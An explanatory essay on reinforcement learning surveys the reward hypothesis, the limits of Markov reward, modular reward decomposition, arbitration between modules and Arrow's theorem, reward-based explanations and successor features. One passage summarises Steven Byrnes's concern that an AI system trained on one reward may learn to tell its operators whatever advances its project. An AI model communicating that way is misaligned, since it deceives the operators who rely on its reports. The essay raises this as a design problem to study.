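u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Here t is a single step, t·A is that step followed by A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may weaken the agent's preference between them, by an amount that depends only on the step, but can't reverse it. If γ(t) is 1 and the two futures are equally likely, the agent doesn't mind which one the step delays.

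The reward follows in one line. Let B be the empty history, give it a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

This has the same form as the return, an immediate reward plus a discounted future. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount produce the same ranking. The discount may vary from step to step, unlike the constant 0.9 in the corridor. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward from the preferences, and a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

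None of this contradicts Ringstrom and Schrater's complaint about lost information. The theorem is about which goals a reward can express. Even if an agent's goal satisfies every axiom, its value function may still merge probability and time into a single number.

### Goals that break the axioms

The engineer who had to keep the risk of fire below 5% breaks the independence axiom if they want the agent to reach the goal as often as possible within that limit. Suppose the engineer compares the two skills from the earlier example, first when the agent is certain to use the skill it is given, and then when it uses that skill with probability one quarter and otherwise stays safely where it is.

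| Plan | Reaches the goal | Burns | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious skill | 80% | 0% | yes |
| Risky skill | 90% | 10% | no |
| Cautious skill, one time in four | 20% | 0% | yes |
| Risky skill, one time in four | 22.5% | 2.5% | yes |

The engineer prefers the cautious skill when the agent is certain to act, and the risky one when it probably won't. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce that switch. If the reward for burning is −3, for example, the cautious skill scores higher both when the agent is certain to act (0.8 to 0.6) and in the lottery (0.20 to 0.15). Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same kind and conclude that such constrained objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. That is a defensible view of rationality, but it won't help an engineer who must meet a legal limit. Ringstrom and Schrater's feasibility doesn't express the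 limit either, because it would rank the risky skill first, at 0.9, though an engineer could apply the limit separately to their option kernels.

The axiom about time fails in simpler cases. Suppose a robot passes through two gates, each with a left and a right lane, and its designer wants it to change lanes between them. At the second gate, the designer prefers whichever lane the robot did not take at the first. The robot's earlier choice can therefore reverse the designer's preference, which the axiom forbids. No reward that depends only on the current gate and lane will produce this behaviour.

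The gates example is a simplified version of one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In the paper, a designer, Alice, must find a reward function that leads a learning agent, Bob, to do the task she has in mind. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of description, the paper proves that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, and it provides efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Whether a suitable reward exists sometimes depends on how strict Alice is. In one world with four policies, no reward makes three of them equally good and the fourth worse, but a reward can place all three above the fourth if Alice lets their values differ.

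The robot's designer can repair the gate example by including the first lane in the state and rewarding a change of lane. The example therefore shows a limit on what reward can express with a given definition of the state. It affects compositionality only because the repair increases the number of states, as in the detective example.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove broader limits, but they use a demanding standard, requiring the reward to rank every policy correctly. They choose it because agents in complex worlds rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters in practice. They note that when a task is specified as a single deterministic policy, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal.

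By this standard, one reward can replace several only if it is a weighted sum of them. That rules out maximising whichever reward is currently lowest, or putting one reward strictly before another. For example, an agent that always puts safety before speed violates the continuity axiom. It prefers arriving fast to arriving slowly, and either to burning, so the axiom requires some gamble between arriving fast and burning to be exactly as good as arriving slowly. But the agent considers any gamble with a chance of burning worse than arriving slowly, and a gamble with no such chance is just arriving fast, which it prefers.

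Risk aversion causes a similar problem. A designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no other Markov reward can express this preference.

These results are also mainly about which tasks a reward can express. The exception is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". Whether an agent obeys this instruction depends on what it could do as well as on what it does. A designer who knew the whole world could penalise the states that allow no return, but would have to revise the reward whenever the world changed, for example when a bridge collapsed, which is a problem for modularity. An option kernel for returning to the start would directly contain the probability of getting back.

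### Conflicting objectives

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that agents maximise reward but argue that the reward should be a list of numbers, one per objective. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises.

Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for care, and a balanced plan scores 4 for both. If the designer combines the scores using non-negative weights that add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so a robot that maximises the weighted sum will never choose the balanced plan. Tossing a coin between the two extreme plans would average 5 for each objective, but every delivery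 would still be either reckless or very slow.

Two of their other arguments do concern compositionality, modularity and interpretability. An agent that sees only the total reward can't tell how much of it came from care, so it has little basis for adapting if its owner starts to value care more. An agent that sees both scores can learn policies for many weightings in advance and switch between them immediately. Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. An agent with one objective can report only the situation it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward, while an agent with several can report what it gave up on one to gain on another.

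These are good reasons not to add the scores together before the agent sees them, but they count only against a single scalar, not against maximising reward. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an agent might develop several internal rewards from a single external one, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain. They think it more practical for designers to supply the separate rewards themselves. Giving each module its own reward extends this idea.

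### Options that keep the reward

Sutton's way of obtaining structure is to derive it from the main reward. Researchers often train options on subtasks that ignore this reward, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest path. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose that each option should instead collect the original reward as it goes, plus a bonus that depends on where it stops. An option that stops in state s after K steps tries to maximise the expected value of

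R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹Rₖ + γᴷ⁻¹z(s)

where the final reward Rₖ is the one received on step K. The stopping value z(s) is

z(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

Here v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the state's value in the main task, and xᵢ(s) measures how strongly the state has some feature i, such as holding the key. The weight wᵢ is what the feature currently adds to the estimate, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values this weight has taken. The option therefore gets credit as if the feature were as valuable now as it sometimes becomes. It learns to fetch the key without incurring needless penalties, so that the agent is prepared for times when the key matters. Without the bonus, every subtask would be roughly the same as the main task, so solving it would add nothing.

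The agent then learns a model of each option and plans with these models as well as its single actions. Sutton and colleagues first tested this in two rooms joined by a hallway, with 72 squares in total. Reaching the goal in the far room earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. The direct route from the start to the hallway crosses a field where every step gives a reward of −1, so the best route goes around the field and gives the start a value of 0.99¹⁷, about 0.84.

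The shortest-path option for reaching the hallway went straight through the field, while the reward-respecting option, with a bonus weight of 1, went round it. Planning eventually found the best policy with either option or with single actions alone. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone, and slowest with the shortest-path option.

With a bonus weight of 100, the reward-respecting option also took the shortest path through the field. The discount factor was 0.99, so arriving one step sooner is worth about 1% of the bonus, which at this weight is nearly as much as the reward lost on a penalised step. A weight of 10 produced an intermediate route and kept most of the advantage in planning.

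A larger test used four rooms, where the agent moved in its intended direction only two thirds of the time. Reward-respecting options again led to the fastest planning, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions (which the agent derives from how the squares connect), and options from the option-critic method. Planning with single actions started slowly but finished slightly ahead of everything else, though Sutton and colleagues caution that this final difference may not be significant.

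Option-critic, which uses only the main reward, learned to reach the goal but rarely produced four distinct and useful skills, and some of its options looked random across most of the rooms. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of separate stopping values. In this experiment, the main reward alone did not divide the agent into good parts. The useful division came from the stopping bonuses, and the researchers had chosen the hallways as the places to stop.

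The experiments also don't test reuse in a new task, because they used the same reward for learning the options and for planning with them. If someone removed the penalty field, the reward-respecting option would keep taking its detour until the agent retrained it, while the shortest-path option would already take the best route. Reward-respecting options therefore suit an agent whose destinations change while the penalties along the way stay the same, and they are less modular when the penalties change too.

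Option models are not very interpretable either. An option model has the discount built in, as the successor representation does, so it would not distinguish the two skills for reaching the hut. Sutton and colleagues simplify the model further by predicting only the average features of the state where the option stops. If an option fetches the key half the time, the model predicts half a key (before discounting). This does not affect planning when the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, but someone reading the model cannot tell that the option sometimes fetches the key and sometimes fails.

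### OaK

People chose the features in those experiments, whereas in Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", the agent chooses them itself. Sutton and colleagues named OaK in 2022 as an extension of their subtask method, and Sutton presented it in a talk that Amii, a Canadian AI institute, published as *The OaK Architecture* (2025). According to a notice of a similar talk from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the agent creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature, learns to solve it, learns a model of what the solution does, and plans with the model. Every component keeps learning throughout the agent's life.

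In an MIT lecture covered by The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that the world is too big for an agent to represent in full. Designers can build in some knowledge, but the agent must be able to form more complex abstractions while it runs. The 2022 paper suggests how the agent might decide which abstractions to keep. A feature's usefulness in planning should influence which features the agent constructs.

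An agent like this would be compositional in much the same way as Ringstrom and Schrater's, because it would plan by chaining models of separate skills. Its modularity is less certain, because although each option has its own subproblem and model, if a feature changes as the agent learns, every option that depends on it may have to change. None of the five steps gives the features names or meanings that a person would recognise.

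OaK also goes well beyond the 2022 experiments, which ran the steps one after another in small grid worlds with features supplied in advance. Sutton has since cofounded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

### Agents that must construct their own state

An agent that invents its own features is constructing part of its state. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) argues that reward alone is not enough to drive this. Precup also co-wrote *Reward is Enough*, so the newer paper revises a position she helped put forward.

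Harutyunyan and colleagues challenge the Markov assumption, that the present state is enough to predict what actions will do. The corridor's designer made sure this held, but in a richer world an agent may have to make it true by its own actions, for example by tidying a workbench or writing an address in a notebook. Such actions bring no immediate reward. Their benefit comes later, and the Bellman equation obscures it by treating the effects of missing information as noise. An agent might discover note-taking by luck, but Harutyunyan and colleagues doubt that it would learn this reliably. They point out that engineers routinely add extra objectives to help deep reinforcement learning systems form good representations.

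They accept that taking notes may well increase reward in the end, but they claim that the pursuit of reward is not what drives it. A defender of scalar reward can answer with Sutton's distinction between the problem and the solution, since reward could still define the problem even if an agent needs extra learning objectives to solve it. Their argument seems stronger as an explanation of why learning from reward is hard than as proof that agents need a second principle.

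The principle they propose is coherence, a good fit between the agent and its environment. To express it, they replace the real numbers in a value estimate with complex numbers, so that each feature φ and each weight w has an angle θ as well as a size. The real part of their product is

|w| |φ| cos(θ_φ − θ_w)

which is largest when the two angles match. The imaginary part measures the mismatch, which they interpret as the agent's confusion. An action can then increase value by reducing confusion, without earning any reward. They offer this as a conceptual sketch and leave algorithms for later work.

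The objection affects interpretability indirectly, and it applies to Ringstrom and Schrater as much as to Sutton. The honey badger's planner receives a state that already records whether the badger has the key. If an agent had to build that record itself, a person could read its option kernels only after working out what its states meant. Coherence might even make modularity harder. Harutyunyan and colleagues want to blur the boundary between an agent and its tools, and an engineer who replaced the notebook would then be replacing part of the agent's memory.

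## Splitting one reward among several modules

Many rewards are sums of separate terms. A delivery robot might gain points for each parcel it delivers, lose points for each collision, and lose a little for the electricity it uses. An ordinary learner receives only the total. In modular reinforcement learning, each term goes to a separate module, which learns its own values, and an arbitrator uses the modules' values to choose one action. If this works, the agent is modular and still maximises the original reward.

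### Adding the modules' values

An arbitrator has to compare actions, so it needs a value for each action as well as each state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Suppose the reward is a sum of n parts:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so for any one policy

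Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

where Qₖ counts only the k-th part of the reward. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent on this equation. Each module gives the arbitrator a number for every available action, and the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. This gives the arbitrator more to work with than a single recommendation from each module would. Two modules with conflicting favourites may share a good second choice, which only the full list of numbers reveals.

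The equation holds only if every module evaluates the same policy. Whether the modules do so depends on how they learn. After each step, a module moves its estimate towards a target, which is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. In the algorithm called Sarsa, what comes next is the action a′ that the arbitrator actually chooses in the new state s′:

target for module k = Rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a′)

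These targets add up to R + γ Q(s′, a′), the target for a single learner that receives the whole reward. The modules together therefore learn what that learner would. Russell and Zimdars show that an agent with Sarsa modules reaches a policy optimal for the total reward.

Q-learning, the best-known alternative, uses a different target:

target for module k = Rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′)

Here each module computes its estimate as if it will control the agent from the next step onwards. But the best action may differ between modules, and the agent can take only one. The sum of the separate maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum, so the totals are too high wherever the modules' best actions differ. Russell and Zimdars warn that this leads to suboptimal behaviour.

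### An agent that never moves

The error can stop an agent completely. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an agent stands where three corridors meet. Each corridor has one empty square and then a fruit worth 1, so any fruit takes two moves to reach. Each fruit has its own module, the agent can move or wait, and the discount factor is 0.9.

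Suppose each module calculates its values as if it will take control after the next action. If the agent waits, each module can reach its fruit at the third action, where it is worth 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.43. If the agent moves into a corridor, the fruit there is worth 0.9. The other two modules would first have to bring the agent back, so their fruits would arrive at the fourth action and are worth 0.729 each. The total for moving is 2.358, so the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again.

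| Action | What the modules assume | First fruit | Second fruit | Third fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | each takes control next | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| Move | each takes control next | 0.90 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 2.358 |
| Wait | the agent then follows its best plan | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| Move | the agent then follows its best plan | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.88 |

No agent can eat three fruits at once. The best feasible plan reaches them at the second, sixth and tenth actions, and modules that correctly evaluate this plan favour moving.

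The agent would also return to the junction if someone placed it one square down a corridor, right next to a fruit, because eating the fruit would total 2.31 and returning would total 2.43. Laroche and colleagues call such a trap an attractor. Adding randomness does not help, because the totals are not tied. In this layout the agent gets stuck at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

Three kinds of module performed differently in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, modules that computed values as if they would take control sent the agent to the middle of the maze, where it stayed until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this and gave nearly optimal play, but it also gave distant fruit so little value that slight random noise in the rewards could hide it. Modules that computed values as if future actions would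 be random did not make the agent stall, but they kept it too far from the ghosts, because a random walk near a ghost often ends badly. The agent therefore rarely collected all the fruit. Modules that predicted the arbitrator's next choice played almost optimally at 0.9 and still performed well with noisy rewards.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this last kind of module leads to the best policy if every module receives the whole state. In Pac-Boy, each fruit module received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was still there, so it could only estimate what the arbitrator would do. Learning still converged in all their experiments, but this isn't guaranteed. A major reason people split rewards is that restricting each module's view leaves it with far fewer states to learn. A fruit module has only 152 states, compared with about 10²⁸ in the full game.

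### Ms. Pac-Man

The best-known success of reward splitting is a program that plays the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own module. The program learned close to 1,800 small value functions, one for reaching each location on each map, and multiplied each one by the points for whatever was at that location. The researchers tested it from the normal start of the game and from random points in games played by a person.

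| Player | Normal start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier programs | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given the positions of objects | 2,423 | 589 |

A3C, a standard algorithm that trains one network on the total reward, trained on 800 million frames of the game, while the modular program used about 150 million. Giving A3C the positions of the objects barely helped it, so reading the screen was not the main difficulty. But the modular program's designers also told it to learn how to reach locations and gave it the value of each object, so the scores do not separate the benefit of splitting the reward from that of this extra knowledge. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, where both methods used an identical network, splitting the reward still gave a clear advantage.

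The location values were for an agent that moves at random. Since every module evaluated this same policy, their values added up correctly for it, although random movement was not the intended behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues found that picking the action with the highest total still worked well in tasks that consist mostly of navigation.

The researchers had to adjust the balance between the modules by hand. When they simply summed the modules' values, the score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell. Once only a few pellets remained, the penalties for ghosts outweighed the value of eating them, and the agent stopped finishing levels. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the combined values for eating to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty from 1,000 to 10. The designers therefore partly determined the trade-off between points and safety, and an agent that strictly maximised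 the game's score might have balanced the two differently.

The general version of Hybrid Reward Architecture lets each module use Q-learning, but Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training. Sarsa has a smaller flaw, because its values include the random exploratory actions that the agent takes only during training. Their algorithm, drQ, finds the action with the highest total value across modules in the next state, and every module uses that action in its target. They prove that drQ converges to the best policy and to the correct values for every component when the agent stores its values in a table.

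*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) also applies the idea to robots, using a separate value branch for each part of the reward. The system calculates how each part would change the policy and adds up the changes. A set of rules adjusts the weight of each part during training.

### Correct values are hard to reuse

Sarsa and drQ make the modules' values add up, but they also make the modules less independent. In the three corridors, the module for the second fruit learns a value of 0.59 because the agent visits another fruit first. If an engineer removes the first fruit's module, the agent goes straight to the second fruit, and the correct value becomes 0.9. The second module then has to relearn its values, even though the engineer didn't change it. A module trained as if it were in control would have learned 0.9 from the start,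 but these values trap the agent at the junction.

In general, modules' values can't both be independent of one another and add up to the right total. Ringstrom and Schrater make a similar complaint, that the values of separate options do not add up to the value of the whole task. Q-decomposition solves this problem only for modules that have learned together.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, show both sides of the problem in simulations of an animal that likes two juices. In the first, going left leads to the most of one juice and going right to the most of the other. If both juices matter equally, the best plan after going left is worth 3.5 and the best plan after going right is worth 4.5. Modules that learned separately by Q-learning gave both directions a total of 5, so the animal had no reason to prefer right. In the second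 simulation, the modules used Sarsa and the priority switched repeatedly between the juices. While the animal pursued one juice, its values for the other became corrupted, and it could not switch back flexibly.

Their remedy is to replace the maximum in Q-learning with a smoother function:

V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a) / τ)]

E is the average over the actions of a default policy, such as choosing at random, and τ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from that default. Modules can then learn separately, and their values combine exactly when the rewards are themselves combined by a soft maximum. This is closer to "get one juice or the other" than to "get as much as possible of both", so it doesn't fully solve the problem for rewards that add up. An agent can also reuse what it has learned through successor features, which store predictions that it can reweight for a new reward.

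Modules must also share a discount factor. Suppose one module gives a reward of 1 for an evening of cards and ignores the future, while another gives 5 for finishing an essay and has a discount factor of 0.9. Finishing the essay today is worth 5. Playing cards today and finishing the essay tomorrow is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so the agent plays cards. The same calculation applies every day, so the essay never gets done. Learning from the agent's actual behaviour does not fix this. Once the essay module learns that playing cards today means never finishing the essay, the total for cards falls to 1 and the agent starts writing. But once the module learns that the agent would write tomorrow, the total for cards today rises back to 5.5.

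### Arbitration without a common scale

Adding the modules' values assumes that their rewards are in the same unit. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) studies a rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Suppose the wolf stands on the right, between the rabbit and the food.

| | Go right | Go left |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.6 |
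| Wolf module | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Total with food rewards ten times larger | 7.5 | 6.9 |

The rabbit goes left. A programmer then replaces its food module with one from another project that has the same preferences but uses rewards ten times larger. The rabbit now goes right and meets the wolf. The design is not modular in practice, because nobody can swap in a module without checking its reward scale against all the others.

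A better arbitration rule might seem to be the answer. In 2006 Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proved that no ideal rule exists, using Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. They treated the modules as voters and the actions as candidates. Simpkins and Isbell list the five properties that an ideal rule would have:

- Universality: it works for any set of modules.
- Unanimity: if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
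- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one module's values by a positive number changes nothing.
- Non-dictatorship: no module always gets its way.

When there are three or more actions, no rule has all five.

If the arbitrator ignores the numerical values the modules give the actions and takes a majority vote between each pair of actions, there may be no overall winner. For example, three modules might rank the actions A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every action loses to another.

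The arbitrator could instead rescale each module's values to run from 0 to 1 and add them. This makes the original scale irrelevant, but it breaks the third condition. Suppose the only actions are A and B, and two modules value A slightly above B while a third values B above A. After rescaling, A gets 2 and B gets 1. Now add an action C, to which the first two modules assign a very low value. Their rescaled values become 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, while the third module's are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. B now wins by 2.8 to 2, so adding an action the agent would never take has switched its choice from A to B.

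A designer must therefore either drop scale invariance or accept a dictator. Dropping scale invariance means requiring a common unit, which amounts to dividing one overall reward among the modules. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas recommended a benevolent dictator, a special module that decides on behalf of the whole agent. Simpkins and Isbell built this module as a reinforcement learner with its own reward. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, receives 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when the wolf catches it and 0.5 for any other step. It ignores the sizes of the modules' values and learns which module to follow in each situation.

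When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added the modules' Sarsa values settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q's score did not fall. The comparison somewhat favours Arbi-Q, because its arbitrator trained on the evaluation score. Arbi-Q follows one module at a time, so it can miss an action that is second best for both modules.

Arbi-Q also loses much of the saving in size. On a grid of 25 squares, each module's table covers 625 combinations of positions, but the arbitrator's must cover all 15,625 unless someone finds a simpler description of the state for it. With two modules and four actions, the arbitrator's table is half the size of a monolithic learner's, and that advantage disappears once there are as many modules as actions.

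Arrow's theorem gives some support to Sutton's side. When modules conflict and have no common unit, the agent needs a way to weigh one goal against another, and both ways around the theorem bring back a single scale. But the theorem does not require the agent to learn every skill from that scale. Arbi-Q's modules learn from their own rewards, and a programmer can reuse them in another agent whose arbitrator has different priorities. The theorem also concerns rules that must work for any set of modules. A designer who knows the modules in advance may find that they rarely conflict, or may accept letting safety overrule everything else.

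*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) proposes an auction for agents that gain and lose objectives while operating. Each objective has its own policy, and the policies bid for control. The objectives all belong to one family, such as reaching various places, which makes the bids easier to compare. An auction between a policy for reaching places and a policy for saving fuel would need some way to convert one kind of bid into the other.

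### Different rewards for different parts

The modules described so far all evaluate the same action. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the more radical argument that some parts of an agent do different jobs and need conflicting rewards.

Byrnes's first example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should receive more reward when the song sounds better. Another part controls whether the bird practises or looks for food. Practice matters most when the song is bad, so this part should receive more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. Sending both parts the same signal would train one of them in the wrong direction. According to Byrnes, the two parts evolved to receive different signals for this reason.

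A single reward could solve the bird's problem. Practice today leads to better songs later, and the return includes later reward, so a patient learner could discover that practice increases its return. On this view, the second signal is a shortcut that saves the bird a long search.

The second example is harder to answer in this way. A camper wakes to see a huge spider running towards him, which feels very bad. If that bad signal trained every part of his brain, it would also train his vision, and one way to avoid the signal is to stop recognising spiders. Reward cannot correct this mistake, because failing to recognise the spider does remove the bad signal. Byrnes concludes that the parts of an agent that form beliefs should learn from something other than the main reward, such as whether their predictions come true.

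Byrnes applies the same reasoning to an AI system that designs solar panels and talks to its operators. If one reward trains both its planning and its choice of words, the system may learn to say whatever helps the solar panel project. Byrnes would train the word-choosing part solely for clear and honest communication. This matters for interpretability because people often rely on what a system tells them about its plans.

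Byrnes offers no specific design, and accepts that some single reward could in principle produce any motivation the designers want. But calculating that reward might require knowing what the system is thinking at each moment, which nobody can yet do reliably. His argument is therefore about what is practical to build, and is compatible with the reward hypothesis as a claim about which goals a reward can express. He also goes beyond Q-decomposition, since his separate rewards need not sum to an overall reward.

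### Explaining a choice by its rewards

Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate scores make decisions easier to explain. Juozapaitis and colleagues show why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting the second action's value from the first's for each type of reward and displaying the differences as bars.

With many types of reward there may be too many bars to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose a spacecraft is about to land and prefers firing its main engine to doing nothing. The following numbers are invented:

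| Type of reward | Advantage of firing the engine |
|---|---|
| Lower speed | +10 |
| Avoiding a crash | +6 |
| Distance to the landing pad | +2 |
| Fuel | −11 |
| Tilt | −1 |

The disadvantages total 12. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is speed and crash avoidance, which total 16. To show why both are necessary, the method drops the smaller one, leaving 10, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 10, which is fuel alone. The explanation is that the engine's effect on speed and crash risk is worth more than the fuel, and the reader can ignore the other two bars.

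Juozapaitis and colleagues used the method on a simulated moon landing. Their agents landed safely, but the researchers were surprised to find that the crash penalty and the landing bonus hardly affected the agents' decisions. Almost all the influence came from shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as those for slowing down and approaching the pad. An engineer would want to know this before changing the shaping rewards or moving the agent somewhere those rewards no longer match the real goal.

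The separate values also exposed mistakes. Some modules predicted large positive values for rewards that could only be negative, and the researchers traced this to the training algorithm amplifying small early errors. In a grid world, an agent whose modules used Q-learning stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The bars showed that it also predicted reward from collecting some gold. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, but bumping into the wall left both apparently available, as with the fruit in the three corridors.

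The explanations are accurate only if the values behind them are accurate. In the same grid world, the Q-learning modules' values differed widely from what the agent would actually receive, so the bars would have misled anyone relying on them to predict the outcome. The drQ values were very close to the true values. Correct arbitration therefore matters for interpretability as well as for reward.

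These were demonstrations for experts. Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested explanations on 124 people and scored how well each person understood how the agent made decisions. Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect the agent's decision), both or neither. People who saw both scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored significantly higher than people who did not. The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of an improvement (p = 0.09).

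*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a similar benefit. Participants judged which rewards mattered more to agents in a Pac-Man game and a driving simulation. Seeing the reward split into parts helped in both. Short clips of the agent's behaviour helped only in Pac-Man, and adding them to the split rewards generally didn't improve judgements further. The combination may have helped with one driving agent whose rewards differed only slightly. Participants who saw both judged that agent correctly about half the time, and the other groups did worse.

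Both studies measured whether people understood an agent's priorities, which is only part of interpretability. Each bar still shows a value, so the two skills for reaching the hut would get bars of the same height. Giving the ravine its own penalty would distinguish the two skills, but only if the designer had thought of ravines when dividing the reward.

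## Building new behaviour from tasks already solved

An agent can solve several tasks separately and later combine the solutions to handle a task it has never practised. This differs from splitting reward among modules, where the agent uses all the modules at once on one task. Several methods combine solutions while still maximising reward, but each works only because it limits how the new task may differ from the old ones.

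### Reweighting stored predictions

The successor representation records how often a policy will visit each state. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to successor features, which predict totals of a few chosen features, such as how many red and blue balls the agent will pick up. The reward must be a weighted sum of these features:

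r = φ · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

Here φ lists the features of a single step, and w lists what each feature is worth in the current task. The weights are the same at every step, so we can take them outside the expected return:

Q(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ · w + γφₜ₊₂ · w + …] = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The successor features ψ(s, a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. They satisfy a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so the agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods. If the reward changes, the agent only needs the new weights to calculate each old policy's value under the new reward.

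It then combines the old policies by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Suppose three corridors lead from a junction. A red ball lies two moves down the left corridor, a blue ball two moves down the right, and a red and a blue ball together three moves down the middle. The episode ends when the agent picks anything up, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has learned one policy for collecting red balls and another for collecting blue ones. From the junction, the red policy goes left and the blue policy goes right, because those balls are nearest.

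| First move, then policy | Red total | Blue total | Value if both colours earn 1 | Value if red earns 1 and blue loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then red policy | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Middle, then red policy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Right, then blue policy | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.90 |

When both colours earn 1, the agent takes the middle corridor and gets 1.62, although neither old policy would have gone that way. One step into the corridor, the pair of balls is closer than anything else, so the red policy would continue towards it. The stored totals include this continuation.

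Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state. If the stored values are off by at most ε, the new policy can fall short of the stored policies by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). But the new policy may not be the best possible one. For example, if the pair of balls were five moves away, both old policies would turn back after one step into the middle corridor, so the agent would collect a single ball, worth 0.90, even though walking to the pair would be worth 2 × 0.9⁴ = 1.31.

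A second theorem limits this loss according to how far the new weights are from the nearest weights the agent has trained on. With exact values, the limit is

2/(1 − γ) × φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size of the feature list. In the example this comes to about 28, while the actual loss is 0.41. The theorem supports the idea that practice on similar tasks helps, but the limit is too loose here to tell an engineer much. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) generalises the representation across policies, which addresses the dependence on a short list of stored ones.

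In their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues used four rooms containing three classes of object. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well, so designers do not always have to supply the features.

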